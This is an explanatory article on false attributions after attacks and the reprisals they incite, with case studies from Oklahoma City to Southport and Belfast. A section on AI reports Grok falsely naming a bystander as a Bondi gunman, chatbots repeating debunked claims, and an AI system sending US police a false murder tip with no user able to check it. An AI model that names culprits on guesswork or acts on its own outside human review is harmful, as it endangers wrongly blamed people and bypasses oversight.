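# AI misinformation about attacks and the violence it can incite

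## How an attack can lead to violence against the wrong people

After a bombing, shooting or stabbing, people often name a culprit before investigators have identified one. Some of these claims are wrong, and threats, riots and killings of uninvolved people have sometimes followed. Witnesses, officials, journalists and anonymous posters have long made such claims, and chatbots, AI systems that generate answers to questions, now make them too.

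The pattern is much older than chatbots. On Wednesday, April 19, 1995, a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. News reports that day said investigators wanted to question two men of "Middle Eastern" appearance, according to the Los Angeles Times article *American Muslims Feel Sting of Accusations in Bombing’s Wake* (1995). Muslims across the country reported hundreds of threats, and a bullet shattered a mosque window in Indianapolis. On Thursday someone threw bricks through the windows of Suhair Al Mosawi, an Iraqi refugee who was seven months pregnant and then lost the baby, according to *Remembering Oklahoma*, an article from the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group. On Friday the authorities named their main suspect, Timothy McVeigh, a white US Army veteran with no connection to Islam. Muslim leaders in Orange County, California, told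 the Los Angeles Times that the threats there stopped the same day.

A false attribution is a wrong claim about who carried out an attack, which group they belong to, or whether the attack happened at all. It usually appears during an unfolding attack, the hours or days before anyone has established the main facts. This period is an information vacuum, when many people want facts but few have been confirmed. On the day of the Oklahoma City bombing, the FBI said it had no immediate information pointing to any group. Yet within hours a Muslim organisation in Los Angeles had received a telephoned threat of retribution, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Muslims Fear Possibility of Backlash*. The correction delay, the time between the first false claim and the first authoritative denial, was about two days.

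Collective blame means holding all members of a group responsible for what one real or supposed member did. A reprisal is violence against the people blamed for an attack or against their group, usually by people who were not victims of the attack. The brick-throwing in Oklahoma was a reprisal.

### From the attack to the reprisal

The path has five steps:

1. An attack happens.
2. For a time, the facts are missing.
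3. A false claim names a culprit or a group.
4. People believe the claim and blame the whole group.
5. Some of them gather and act.

An attack starts this sequence only if many people hear of it and see it as an attack on people like themselves. Preventing the attack itself is a separate subject and a job for police and intelligence services.

An information vacuum forms when people look for answers faster than investigators can establish them, which is nearly always the case. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, traced the 72 hours after the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney on December 14, 2025, when a father and son killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration. In its account, newsrooms rely on eyewitnesses and social media for roughly the first six hours, and verified details replace speculation only between the second and third day. These times are based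 on one attack and are a rough guide at best. Officials can shorten the vacuum by releasing facts early, and the New South Wales police used Facebook that evening to try to stop rumours. But officials also make mistakes during this period. At Bondi, the police and the media at first mistook a local resident for a possible third attacker.

A false claim about an attack needs someone to make it and a culprit the audience already half expects. After the 2011 attacks in Norway, counter-terrorism experts implicated Al Qaeda. Police then arrested Anders Behring Breivik, whom they described as a right-wing Christian fundamentalist (*Muslims feel sting of initial blame*, Los Angeles Times, 2011). People also wrongly suspected Muslims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, because Muslim extremists had bombed the World Trade Center two years earlier. If people guess the culprit they expect, they will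 falsely blame the same groups repeatedly. A false claim does not get started if the people and systems that others consult say that nobody knows yet who was responsible.

Correcting a false report can change what people believe about an attack, but less than one might hope. Psychologists have found that people go on reasoning from a false report after learning that it is false, which they call the continued influence effect. Even people who accept a correction may still blame the culprit's neighbours and fellow worshippers, because learning who carried out an attack does not show them that these others are innocent. In 1995 a caller told the Islamic Center of San Diego that it would be blown up on Friday if it was proved that Arabs were responsible for a bombing. Accurate news lifted that threat only because the bomber was not an Arab.

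Violence requires willing people and a target within reach, and it often takes a group, as in the riots that followed the 2024 Southport stabbings in England. The obstacles at this stage are physical. In 1995, for example, private guards watched the doors of the Islamic Center in Los Angeles, and a Muslim school in Garden Grove locked its gates.

Real cases can skip steps. One person can make a threatening phone call or throw a brick without a crowd, and someone who wrongly believes that a particular man is the gunman can threaten him without blaming any group.

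### Why people blame the whole group

People who retaliate after an attack were often not harmed by it themselves, and they often hurt people who had no part in it. In *Vicarious Retribution*, Lickel, Miller and colleagues (2006) named this behaviour and proposed a theory to explain it. Vicarious retribution occurs when a member of one group attacks members of another over a harm to a fellow member that had no personal consequences for the person retaliating. The theory emphasises two factors. The first is identification with one's own group. The more the group matters to a person's sense of self, the stronger their motive to retaliate when a fellow member is harmed. The second is "entitativity", the degree to which the other group looks like a single unit with common goals and close ties, which makes its members seem interchangeable. People also punish a tight-knit group more readily when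 it lacks the power to retaliate.

Experiments support the part about entitativity. Pereira and van Prooijen (2018), in *Why we sometimes punish the innocent*, told 203 Americans about vandalism by teenagers at a summer camp and asked how far they supported various punishments, on a scale from 1 to 7. Support averaged 5.6 for punishing a single known culprit, 4.8 for punishing a whole group of campers who were friends from one sports team, and 4.2 for punishing a whole group who had not known each other before. In a laboratory version with 62 Dutch students, an actor made a rude gesture behind the experimenter's back. Participants supported punishing his whole group about as strongly as punishing him alone, provided the group wore matching sweaters and behaved like friends. The participants in these studies were uninvolved onlookers and the penalties were mild, such as apologies and extra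 chores, so the results show a habit of judgment but are little evidence about violence. In the group versions of the camp story, nobody could identify the two vandals, which is roughly the public's position in an information vacuum.

Vasquez, Welborne and colleagues came closer to measuring violence in *Any of Them Will Do*. They asked 358 London pupils aged 11 to 16 to imagine that a rival group had attacked a friend, and to say how willing they would be to retaliate against members who had taken no part. Pupils who saw the rivals as a tight unit were more willing. The combination of strong loyalty and a unified-looking enemy made a difference only among gang members, which suggests that the setting and its norms matter a good deal.

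*Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims* (2018) measured collective blame after a real attack. In the weeks after the Paris attacks of November 2015, Bruneau, Kteily and Falk asked 193 non-Muslim Americans to rate how responsible "Muslims in general" were, from 0 to 100. The average was 36, but answers varied widely. People who blamed Muslims more were also more likely to see them as savage or barbaric (a correlation of 0.71) and to sign petitions against them (0.56).

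Correlations like these cannot show what causes what, but the same researchers also ran an experiment. After the 2016 attack at Brussels Airport, they randomly assigned 1,765 people to watch one of nine short videos or none. People who saw no video put Muslims' responsibility at 30. A three-minute interview portraying Muslims as backward and violent raised the figure to 40. The researchers hoped the other eight videos would lower it, but only one clearly did, to 21. In that video, a Muslim woman pointed out that people blame all Muslims for Muslim extremists but do not blame all Christians for Christian ones. Short videos could therefore raise or lower collective blame, but none directly changed support for anti-Muslim policies. Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola (2020) reported in *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims* that a later exercise based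 on the woman's argument had effects that lasted a year.

Blame may not always be the motive. Cushman, Durwin and Lively found that people who endorse vicarious punishment tend not to think its target morally responsible. They point out that where no state keeps order, threatening a man's relatives can deter him. Gollwitzer's experiments on displaced revenge fit this reading, since people found revenge most satisfying when it sent a message to the original offender. After a false attribution, the avengers do not know that the group they attack contains no offender to receive their message.

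There is a large gap between harsh opinions and actual violence. In *Reciprocal escalation of violent extremism*, Obaidi, Bergh and Dovidio (2025) gave non-Muslim Danes a deliberately exaggerated summary of real findings, according to which Muslims in Scandinavia had endorsed violence against the majority. These readers became more willing to use violence to defend non-Muslims than people who had read about wearing glasses while driving. The researchers then told Muslim Danes about that reaction, reported the Muslims' answers to the first group, and completed a second round. Compared with the control groups, the effect of learning about the other side's hostility grew over time in both samples, although the Muslim sample showed no clear effect at first, and 56% of each sample dropped out between rounds. In the first round, average willingness was only 2.3 among non-Muslims and 2.4 among Muslims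 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the most common answer overall was the lowest possible. Most people would therefore not act, but if a million people believe a false claim, a crowd of a hundred can form even if only one in ten thousand of them acts.

### A person, a group or a state

When false blame falls on a named person, the danger is concentrated on them because strangers can find their phone number or home. After the Bondi shooting, a Sydney man who shared a first and last name with one of the gunmen received death threats and was afraid to leave home, The Star reported in *'Terrified' Sydney man misidentified as Bondi shooter* (2025). The mistake was easy to expose because the real suspect was in hospital with critical injuries, as the German broadcaster DW pointed out, while the wrong man was speaking in a video on X.

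Sharing a suspect's name can be enough to make someone a target, even when no attack is unfolding. In October 2026, strangers sent abusive texts to a University of Pennsylvania graduate student and threatened his family and friends because he had the same name as a man accused of a 2024 rape at Cornell University (Wallack, Nover and Waldvogel, 2026, *He shares a name with a Cornell rape suspect*). *Online 'witch hunt' sweeps up Asians misidentified as Cornell rape accused* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an Indonesian man was also targeted.

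When a group is blamed for an attack, any of its members can become a target, and the violence spreads over a wide area. About 200 anti-Muslim incidents were reported in the days after the Oklahoma City bombing, according to Religion News Service (1996). The Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), an advocacy group that documented the backlash, listed a suspected arson at a mosque, drive-by shootings at Islamic centers and assaults on Muslim students. Avengers also mistake outsiders for members of the group. A website that collected reports of harassment and hate crimes against Sikhs, who are not Muslims, had received 274 complaints before the end of September 2001, according to SPLC's *Raging Against the Other*.

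One person can be both kinds of target. *Muslim Bashing in the Wake of Boston Bombing* (Gray, 2013) describes how a bystander at the 2013 Boston Marathon tackled a Saudi student injured by the bomb, and how the New York Post labelled the student a suspect.

People may also blame a state. Isikoff recalls in *Oklahoma City Bombing's Unanswered Questions in New Book* that cable news shows in 1995 reported that the Oklahoma City bombing might be the work of Saddam Hussein, then ruler of Iraq. Any reprisal against a foreign state would have to come from a government and its armed forces. More people could check the claim beforehand, but far more people would die if they failed to. A crowd could still attack that state's nationals who live nearby.

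### Mistakes and lies

Researchers usually call a false claim misinformation when the person spreading it does not mean to deceive, and disinformation when they do. The wrong guesses about who bombed Oklahoma City in 1995 look like misinformation. Hours after the bombing, the terrorism commentator Steven Emerson said on CBS that the intent to kill as many people as possible was "a Middle Eastern trait". In the American Journalism Review's *Jumping to Conclusions in Oklahoma City?*, Emerson replied that he had meant only a fanatical minority, and that many other experts had seen the same resemblance to Middle Eastern terrorism. His defence does not make the guess any better, but it describes a mistake rather than a deliberate deception.

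Some of the false claims after the Bondi attack were deliberate lies. *From Confusion to Extremism* (Lala, 2026) describes an AI-made video in which the federal police commissioner appeared to announce the arrest of four Indian nationals. Whoever made the video knew it was false, but many of the people who shared it probably did not. Although this difference does not matter to the people blamed, it matters for remedies, because a correction may persuade an honest sharer but will not deter a forger.

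### What AI can do along the way

AI can generate the false material. Besides the fake commissioner, Lala reports a video of the New South Wales premier cancelling Pakistani visas, in which his American accent showed that it was fake. Forgers made a picture of a victim having fake blood applied, to suggest that actors had staged the attack. Fact-checkers cited in EBU's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* noticed garbled lettering on the victim's T-shirt.

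AI software can also collect posts about an attack, rewrite them as a news item or a summary of what is trending, and republish them. This can do harm even if the software invents nothing, because a rumour written like a news report looks as though a reporter has checked it.

AI can also spread misinformation when it answers questions. Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users who asked about footage from Bondi that Ahmed Al Ahmed, the bystander who had confronted one of the gunmen, was one of the perpetrators. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fakes and false claims in circulation and got misinformation from more than one, in some cases after it had published a fact check. A chatbot can give false answers without anyone behind it intending to deceive. Many chatbots search the web and social media before they answer (a step called retrieval),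 and during an information vacuum that search can turn up other people's guesses and forgeries. A chatbot can also abstain, which means saying that something is not yet known instead of giving its best guess.

In a recent incident that fits none of these roles, an AI system sent US police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Euronews' *Claude AI sent US police a false murder tip, authorities say* (2026). No user had the chance to judge the claim before it reached the police.

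## Cases in which false blame was followed by violence

People made most of the false claims in the cases below, and several of the cases predate ChatGPT. The cases show how much harm false blame could do before chatbots had any part in it. The Southport case is the best documented, because journalists timed the main posts to the minute and senior police officers answered questions about it in Parliament.

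### Southport, July 2024

Shortly before noon on July 29, 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana attacked a children's dance class in Southport, a seaside town in north-west England. He killed three girls and injured ten others. Just after 13:00, Merseyside Police announced that armed officers had detained a male and seized a knife. They released little more information for the next four hours, which is normal in England, especially when a suspect is under 18.

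About three hours after the attack, a local man wrote on LinkedIn that a migrant had murdered children at a holiday club and that it was time to close the borders. The post implied that his own children had been at the scene, but the BBC's *How a deleted LinkedIn post was weaponised and seen by millions* reports that they had been turned away because the class was full. Only a few hundred people saw the original post before LinkedIn removed it, but screenshots of it drew more than three million views on X.

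At 16:23 Upuknews, a news website based in India, shared the claim as "confirmed", and a leader of the far-right group Britain First posted the screenshot at the same time. Thirteen minutes later a political activist said he had confirmed that the post was authentic. He may have been right, but an authentic post can still contain a false claim. The man who wrote the post told the BBC that he had only passed on what others told him and had believed it, so the rumour may well have started as an honest mistake.

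At 16:49 the name "Ali-Al-Shakati" appeared on X next to the screenshot, but no such person was involved. *From rumours to riots* (2024), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, lists the accompanying claims that he was an asylum seeker who had come by boat the year before, was known to mental health services in Liverpool, and was on an "MI6 watch list". MI5, not MI6, handles domestic terrorism, so the last detail could not have been right. At 17:09 the actor Laurence Fox, who leads a small right-wing party, reposted the name with the words "Close the borders", and his post was viewed 500,000 times.

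Accounts differ on who published the name first. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, traces it to Channel3Now, a website that mostly covered violent incidents. ISD concluded that an X user had apparently used it first and that Channel3Now had then copied it into an article. In an interview published as WFDD's *UK's worst riots in years were incited by online disinformation*, the disinformation researcher Marc Owen Jones attributed the first documented use to a woman in Cheshire. The BBC attributes the 16:49 post to Bernie Spofforth, apparently the same woman, who says she copied the name from a since-deleted post. Police arrested her and released her without charge, and she denies wrongdoing. Her post is the earliest documented use of the name, but it is not known who made it up.

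According to Amnesty International's *UK* (2025), X posts speculating that the attacker was a Muslim, a refugee, a foreigner or someone who had arrived by boat received an estimated 27 million impressions within 24 hours. An impression is one display of a post on a screen, so far fewer than 27 million people saw these claims. Misbar's *How false narratives fueled violence in Southport* (2024), by an Arab fact-checking organisation, uses the figure in the same way, but some accounts wrongly attribute all 27 million views to a single post. An account called Europe Invasion published that post soon after news of the attack broke, and described the suspect as "alleged to be a Muslim immigrant". Amnesty International reports that it had over four million views. GNET found 6.8 million for a post of this kind by August 8, which probably reflects a later count.

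Some people also forged evidence. GNET describes an image of a fake Guardian headline containing the invented name. The lettering and shade of red did not quite match the newspaper's.

#### What the police denied, and when

The rumour combined three claims, and the police addressed some sooner than others. At 17:25 on Monday they announced the arrest of a 17-year-old from the Lancashire village of Banks. Later that evening they said he was from Cardiff and, after checking, that he was born there. Within hours, they had contradicted the claim that he was an immigrant.

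The denial of the name took longer, about 19 hours. The Independent's *How lies and disinformation about Southport knife attack suspect led to riots* quotes the statement, issued shortly after midday on Tuesday, in which police called the name incorrect and asked people not to speculate. ISD counted more than 30,000 mentions of the name on X by 15:00, from over 18,000 accounts. About nine hours after the denial, TikTok was still suggesting "Ali al-Shakati arrested in Southport" to people who searched for the town.

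In the first days, the police did not deny the claim that the suspect was a Muslim. People who attacked the Southport mosque on Tuesday, July 30, had therefore heard no official denial of it, although the police had already contradicted the rest of the story. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Serena Kennedy, the chief constable of Merseyside, told members of Parliament that she wanted to announce the suspect's religion along with the charges on the night of July 31, as riots spread. Local prosecutors spent about 90 minutes arguing that this could harm the trial, and she left it out. The prosecutors' national press office had emailed at 23:30 to say it had no objection, but Kennedy and her colleagues were already preparing for the press conference and did not see the message.

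Rudakubana's parents were Rwandan and attended church. In October 2024 prosecutors also charged him with possessing an al-Qaeda training manual, and some people took the charge as proof that the rumour was true. Investigators found no sign that he was committed to Islamism or any other ideology.

#### The first riot

About six hours after the stabbings, someone set up a group on the messaging app Telegram called Southport Wake Up, which urged people to protest at 20:00 on Tuesday on St Luke's Road, close to the crime scene and the mosque. Posters for the event spread to X, TikTok and Facebook. The police had seen some of this, but it was hard to tell where and when people would gather because, Kennedy told the committee, people were circulating ten locations and three dates.

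About 1,000 people came to a vigil for the victims that evening. Kennedy estimated that about 70 others had clearly not come to mourn. When the vigil ended, they gathered outside the town hall, and at 19:40 they moved towards the mosque, which had people inside. Officers dressed for a community event formed a line around it. The violence began within seven minutes. Rioters threw bricks at the mosque and the police, and set police vehicles on fire. Global Player's *Southport riots* reports 53 injured officers, up from an early count of 39.

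ISD noted at the time that Merseyside Police held the far-right English Defence League responsible for organising the protest. By February 2025 Kennedy was more careful, saying that calls to attend had passed through far-right channels "as well as other channels" and that there was "definitely an element" of the far right.

#### The spread to other towns

Organisers in London planned a protest before the Southport riot. Assistant Commissioner Matt Twist told the committee that at 19:00 on Tuesday, 40 minutes before the group in Southport set off for the mosque, London's police received notice of a protest at Downing Street. Up to about 1,000 people came on Wednesday. Some threw objects at officers and tried to break through police lines, and the police made 111 arrests, mostly for breaking the conditions they had set for the protest. Disorder also broke out in Hartlepool, Manchester and Aldershot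 that night.

On Thursday, August 1, a judge allowed the press to name Rudakubana. The worst violence came that weekend, on August 3 and 4. In Rotherham, a crowd tried to burn a hotel with asylum seekers inside. Amnesty International also describes attacks on businesses linked to immigrants, and improvised "checkpoints" where rioters stopped traffic. Kennedy said recorded hate crimes in Merseyside rose from the usual figure of about 130 to about 170 that week. The disorder faded after August 7, when large anti-racist crowds came out in many cities and few rioters appeared. The National Police Chiefs' Council counted about 1,280 arrests and nearly 800 charges by the end of August, and arrests passed 1,800 the following year.

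Official bodies have since partly blamed the false claims for the riots. Ofcom, the communications regulator, concluded in October 2024 that posts appeared "to have contributed to the significant violent disorder". It noted that accounts with more than 100,000 followers had called the attacker a Muslim asylum seeker. The Home Affairs Committee's *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) criticised the shortage of official information, which had allowed misinformation to grow. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) placed more blame on the platforms, whose business models had rewarded the spread of false claims. The claims came before the riots, but it is harder to establish how far they caused them.

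The violence also led to more misinformation. Munk analysed 40 English-language journalistic, institutional and investigative sources, dividing the events into the periods before, during and after mobilisation. Munk found that the false claims reappeared online after the riots as "proof".

### Mandalay, 2014

Around July 1, 2014, a website reported a rape that had not happened, accusing two Muslim brothers who owned a teashop in Mandalay, Myanmar's second-largest city, of attacking a Buddhist employee. The story named the men and the shop, and Ashin Wirathu, a nationalist monk with a large following on Facebook, shared it there. Within about a day, several hundred people had gathered at the teashop. Over the following nights, rioters killed two men, one Muslim and one Buddhist, and injured about 20 people.

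Officials wanted Facebook to act but did not know whom to call. *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* (2018), by the journalist Timothy McLaughlin, describes how they asked a consultant at the accounting firm Deloitte to reach the company, and how the government then blocked the site. The riots soon died down, but the authorities imposed a curfew at about the same time, so it is unclear how much the block helped.

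Almost three weeks after the first post, the authorities announced that the woman had admitted to making the accusation for money, on behalf of people who had a dispute with the brothers. A court later convicted her and several others. The claim was a deliberate lie, but most of the people who gathered at the teashop presumably believed it.

### Sri Lanka, 2018

Two separate falsehoods preceded anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka in early 2018. The first began on February 26 in the eastern town of Ampara, when a customer in a Muslim family's restaurant found a lump in his curry and accused the staff of adding a drug to sterilise members of the Sinhalese majority. *Where Countries Are Tinderboxes and Facebook Is a Match* (Amanda Taub and Max Fisher, The New York Times, 2018) reports that the man at the till spoke little Sinhala, did not understand the accusation, and mumbled something that sounded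 like agreement. A crowd beat him, wrecked the restaurant and set fire to a mosque. A video of his supposed confession then spread on Facebook. Government scientists later found that the lump was flour, and no pill that permanently sterilises people exists.

The second falsehood grew out of a real attack. On February 22, four Muslim men beat a Sinhalese lorry driver after a traffic dispute in Kandy district, in the centre of the island. He died in early March. People blamed the right men, and the police had already arrested suspects, but people on Facebook and WhatsApp falsely described the killing as part of a Muslim plot against the Sinhalese majority. Around two days after his death, mobs began burning Muslim homes, shops and mosques across the district. At least two people died, one of them a young Muslim man trapped in a burning house.

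The government declared a state of emergency and blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and other services for about a week. In 2020 Facebook apologised for its role, after consultants it had hired concluded that rumours and hate speech on the platform may have led to violence.

Unlike the rioters in Southport, those in Kandy already knew who had killed the driver, and they blamed all Muslims for it. An accurate fact-check of who was responsible would therefore not have helped the district's Muslims.

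### The Indian lynchings, 2017–18

In India, crowds killed people over crimes that nobody had committed. From early 2017, WhatsApp messages warned parents that gangs were in the area to steal children. One widely shared video seemed to show a man on a motorcycle snatching a boy from a street. The footage came from a child-safety film made in Karachi, Pakistan. Someone had cut off the ending, in which the man returns the boy and holds up a sign asking viewers to look after their children.

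IndiaSpend, a data journalism website, counted 69 mob attacks in India over rumours of child kidnapping between January 2017 and early July 2018. The attacks killed 33 people. In May 2017, mobs in the state of Jharkhand killed seven men in one day. On July 1, 2018, villagers in Rainpada, Maharashtra, beat five men from a nomadic community to death after one of them reportedly spoke to a child. A few days earlier, a mob in Tripura had killed Sukanta Chakraborty, whom local authorities had hired to travel to villages and tell people that the rumours were false.

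The central government told Parliament in 2018 that its crime statistics contained no separate figure for lynchings, so the best totals come from journalists who searched news reports. These counts probably miss attacks that no newspaper covered.

Unlike a real attack, a rumoured threat has no victim or crime scene, so investigators have no culprit to find and no arrest can settle the matter. Reliable information about an attack usually emerges within days, whereas a warning about kidnappers can circulate for months, and officials who want to refute it have to prove a negative. People who believe that a kidnapper is standing in front of them think they are protecting a child, so these killings are not strictly reprisals. Any stranger who seems out of place is at risk, and violence can begin within minutes of a chance meeting.

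### Torre Pacheco, 2025

Torre Pacheco is a farming town of about 40,000 people in south-eastern Spain, where many field workers come from Morocco. In the early hours of July 9, 2025, a young man beat up a 68-year-old resident who was out walking. A video of an older man being attacked soon spread on social media as footage of the crime, but Spanish fact-checkers established that it showed a different assault.

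Far-right channels on Telegram, including a group called Deport Them Now, called for a "hunt" for North Africans. Violence broke out on the night of July 11, about two days after the assault, and continued for several nights. Masked men with sticks went looking for Moroccans, some young residents of North African origin fought back, and attackers smashed up a kebab shop. At least five people were injured. Police arrested more than a dozen people, including the suspected leader of Deport Them Now, who was arrested on suspicion of inciting hatred.

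As in Kandy, the rumour was partly right. The police arrested three men of North African origin over the assault, none of whom lived in Torre Pacheco. The video was false and the blame placed on the town's Moroccans was unjust, but anyone who checked the claim that the attacker was North African would have found it to be true.

### The al-Ahli hospital explosion, October 2023

On the evening of October 17, 2023, ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, an explosion killed many people sheltering in the grounds of the al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike and said at least 500 people had died, a figure it later changed to 471. International news organisations repeated the claim within minutes. Israel denied responsibility that night and blamed a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.

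Within hours, crowds tried to storm the Israeli embassy in Amman, clashed with security forces near the US embassy outside Beirut, and fought Palestinian police in the West Bank. In the Tunisian town of El Hamma, people set fire to a historic Jewish shrine. Early the next morning, attackers threw petrol bombs at a synagogue in Berlin, although the timing alone does not prove that they were reacting to the hospital explosion. Jews in Tunisia and Germany had no part in the explosion, whoever caused it.

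Most of the evidence points away from an Israeli air strike. The crater was small, and the buildings around it were still standing. American, British, French and Canadian officials judged that a Palestinian rocket was the likely cause. US intelligence estimated that the explosion probably killed between 100 and 300 people. Human Rights Watch, which often criticises Israel, concluded in *Gaza: Findings on October 17 al-Ahli Hospital Explosion* (2023) that the evidence pointed to a misfired rocket of a type that Palestinian groups commonly use. It also called for a full investigation, because it could not inspect the site or the weapon's remains.

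The New York Times showed that a video cited by Israeli and American officials did not show the rocket that hit the hospital, and the research group Forensic Architecture has disputed Israel's account more broadly. The first claim is therefore only probably false. The Times conceded in an editors' note that its early coverage had relied too heavily on Hamas's account. Millions of people were already angry about the bombing of Gaza, so some of these protests might have happened anyway.

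### People wrongly named

In the cases journalists have followed closely, blame that falls on one person has usually led to threats rather than mobs. Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University in Rhode Island, had been missing for a month when bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on April 15, 2013. Three days later, the FBI published photographs of two unnamed suspects, and users of the discussion site Reddit thought one of them looked like Tripathi. Overnight, people on Twitter claimed that Boston police had said his name over the radio. Alexis Madrigal of The Atlantic later checked the recordings and found no mention of his name.

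Some journalists repeated the name, and Tripathi's family received many hostile calls and messages before dawn. By morning the press had identified the real suspects, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. On April 23 members of Brown's rowing team spotted Tripathi's body in a river in Providence. He had probably died around the time he disappeared, well before the bombing. A manager at Reddit apologised publicly to the family.

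After a man stabbed six people to death at a shopping centre in Bondi Junction, Sydney, on April 13, 2024, accounts on X similarly blamed Benjamin Cohen, a 20-year-old student in the city. Cohen is Jewish, and several of the accounts added antisemitic comments. The next morning, the television network Seven named him on air as the attacker. Police identified the killer that same morning as Joel Cauchi, who had a long history of mental illness. Cohen received abusive messages, and Seven apologised and paid him a settlement. Cauchi had died at the scene, so public safety did not depend on identifying the attacker quickly.

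People took a Facebook photograph of the Sydney man who shared a name with one of the December 2025 Bondi Beach gunmen and circulated it as a picture of the killer. In the photograph, he wore a Pakistan cricket shirt. He went to the Pakistani consulate for help, and it published a video in which he asked people to stop. His case differs from Cohen's because the name was right and only the photograph showed the wrong man, so a news outlet that checked only the name would not have found the error.

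### A false rumour without an attack

On the night of November 5, 2026, people in Meadow Well, a housing estate in North Tyneside in north-east England, threw bricks and fireworks at emergency crews. *Northumbria Police links Meadow Well violence to misinformation* (Carter, 2026) reports that residents wrongly believed a building would become a house in multiple occupation, meaning a home shared by tenants who are not one household, when the plan was for a supermarket. The police published the real plan in the hope of preventing more disorder. *Bonfire Night violence condemned as six arrested* (One News Page, 2026) carries a BBC summary with the same explanation, but does not make clear whether all six arrests took place in Meadow Well. Nobody had been attacked beforehand and nobody was falsely accused of an attack, so the case is evidence about rumours and disorder in general, not about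 false blame.

### What the cases have in common

In most cases where mobs formed, many people nearby already distrusted the blamed group. Most of the claims were also tied to a specific place where people could gather. The Mandalay story named a teashop, the accusation in Ampara began inside a restaurant, and the posters for Southport gave a street and a time.

An early denial did not reliably prevent violence. The Southport police rejected the invented name more than seven hours before the riot. In Mandalay, the truth took weeks to emerge, long after the riots had ended. After people were wrongly named in Boston and Sydney, the police or the press identified the real attackers within hours or a day, which gave the public someone else to blame.

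These cases are on record because harm followed, so they cannot show how often people make similar false claims and no harm follows.

| Case | False or unproven claim | Main channel | Time from claim to violence or threats | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southport, 2024 | Attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker with an invented name | X, Telegram, TikTok | About 29 hours | 53 officers injured in the first riot; riots in many towns |
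| Mandalay, 2014 | Muslim teashop owners raped an employee | Website, then Facebook | About a day | Two deaths, about 20 injuries |
| Ampara, Sri Lanka, 2018 | Restaurant put sterilising drugs in food | Word of mouth, then Facebook | Hours at most | One man beaten; restaurant and mosque attacked |
| Kandy, Sri Lanka, 2018 | A killing was part of a Muslim plot | Facebook, WhatsApp | Days | At least two deaths; many homes, shops and mosques burned |
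| India, 2017–18 | Strangers were stealing children | WhatsApp | Minutes to weeks | 33 deaths in 69 attacks |
| Torre Pacheco, 2025 | Unrelated video showed the assault; local Moroccans to blame | Social media, Telegram | About two days | At least five injuries |
| Al-Ahli, 2023 | Israeli air strike hit the hospital (probably false) | Officials, news media | Hours | Attacks on embassies and Jewish sites |
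| Sunil Tripathi, 2013 | Missing student was a bomber | Reddit, Twitter | Hours | Threats and abuse to his family |
| Benjamin Cohen, 2024 | Student was the attacker | X, then television | Hours | Abuse |
| Sydney namesake, 2025 | Photograph showed the gunman | Social media | Hours | Death threats |
| Meadow Well, 2026 | Building would become shared housing (no attack) | Local rumour | Unknown | Emergency crews attacked |

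## How far the false claim caused the violence

In most of the cases above, violence followed a false claim, but that order does not prove that the claim caused the violence. The test is whether the violence would have happened without the claim, and the answer can differ for different parts of the same event. For example, people might have rioted even without a rumour, but attacked a different building.

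The answer also depends on what would have replaced the rumour. If nobody had invented a name for the Southport attacker, people would still have known that someone had murdered three girls, and they would have kept guessing who he was. A fairer comparison is with a world in which they had learned the truth about him at once. Two later attacks in the UK offer rough comparisons.

### Southport, Belfast and Liverpool

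The main claim that preceded the Southport riots was false, but the equivalent claim about a stabbing in Belfast two years later was true. On the night of June 8, 2026, a man with a kitchen knife attacked another man in the north of the city and blinded him in one eye. Passers-by subdued the attacker, and a graphic video of the stabbing spread quickly. Police arrested a 30-year-old Sudanese man, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. He had come to Northern Ireland in February 2023, claimed asylum and received permission to stay until 2028, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Much calmer’ night in Northern Ireland as disorder reduces after knife attack* (2026).

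Riots began the next evening. Associated Press' *What to know about the stabbing that set off fiery riots* (2026) describes masked men setting fire to homes where they believed immigrants lived, burning a bus and throwing rocks at police. More than two dozen people lost their homes, and 12 officers were injured. A smaller riot followed on Wednesday. Belfast Media's *35 arrests made to date following Belfast disorder in June* reports that police had made 35 arrests by July. One resident, originally from Congo, told the Associated Press that he had lived on his street for almost ten years and got on well with his neighbours, but now wondered whether he would be next. He and the people whose homes burned had nothing to do with the stabbing, just as the worshippers in the Southport mosque had nothing to do with the murders there.

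Some false claims circulated in Belfast too. An anti-immigration activist said on a livestream that there was a second suspect, which Raymond (2026), in *Debunked*, found to be untrue. However, the claim at the centre of people's anger was correct.

Northern Ireland had seen similar violence a year earlier. In June 2025, prosecutors charged two 14-year-old Roma boys with the attempted rape of a girl in Ballymena. Rioters attacked the homes of ethnic minorities and injured more than 100 police officers. Raymond (2026) notes in *‘Civil war is coming’* that the prosecutors later dropped the charges. That does not prove the accusation false, but either way it reached the public through a criminal charge rather than an anonymous post.

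In the third case, people made the same false claim as at Southport, but no riot followed. On May 26, 2025, a man drove into the crowd at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade and injured more than 100 people. Within about two hours, Merseyside Police, which had also dealt with Southport, said it had arrested a 53-year-old white British man from the Liverpool area. Researchers at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, concluded that this statement had helped prevent unrest, according to The Guardian's *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK* (2025). They also credited councillors, emergency services and community leaders, who repeated the same facts.

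*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026), by a co-author of the CETaS analysis, reports that 40% of the speculation that the driver in Liverpool was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from inauthentic accounts, apparently run to make money from attention. The number of posts is therefore an unreliable measure of how many people believe a rumour. Much of the apparent anger may come from people who do not care whether the claim is true, although others can still read their posts and believe them.

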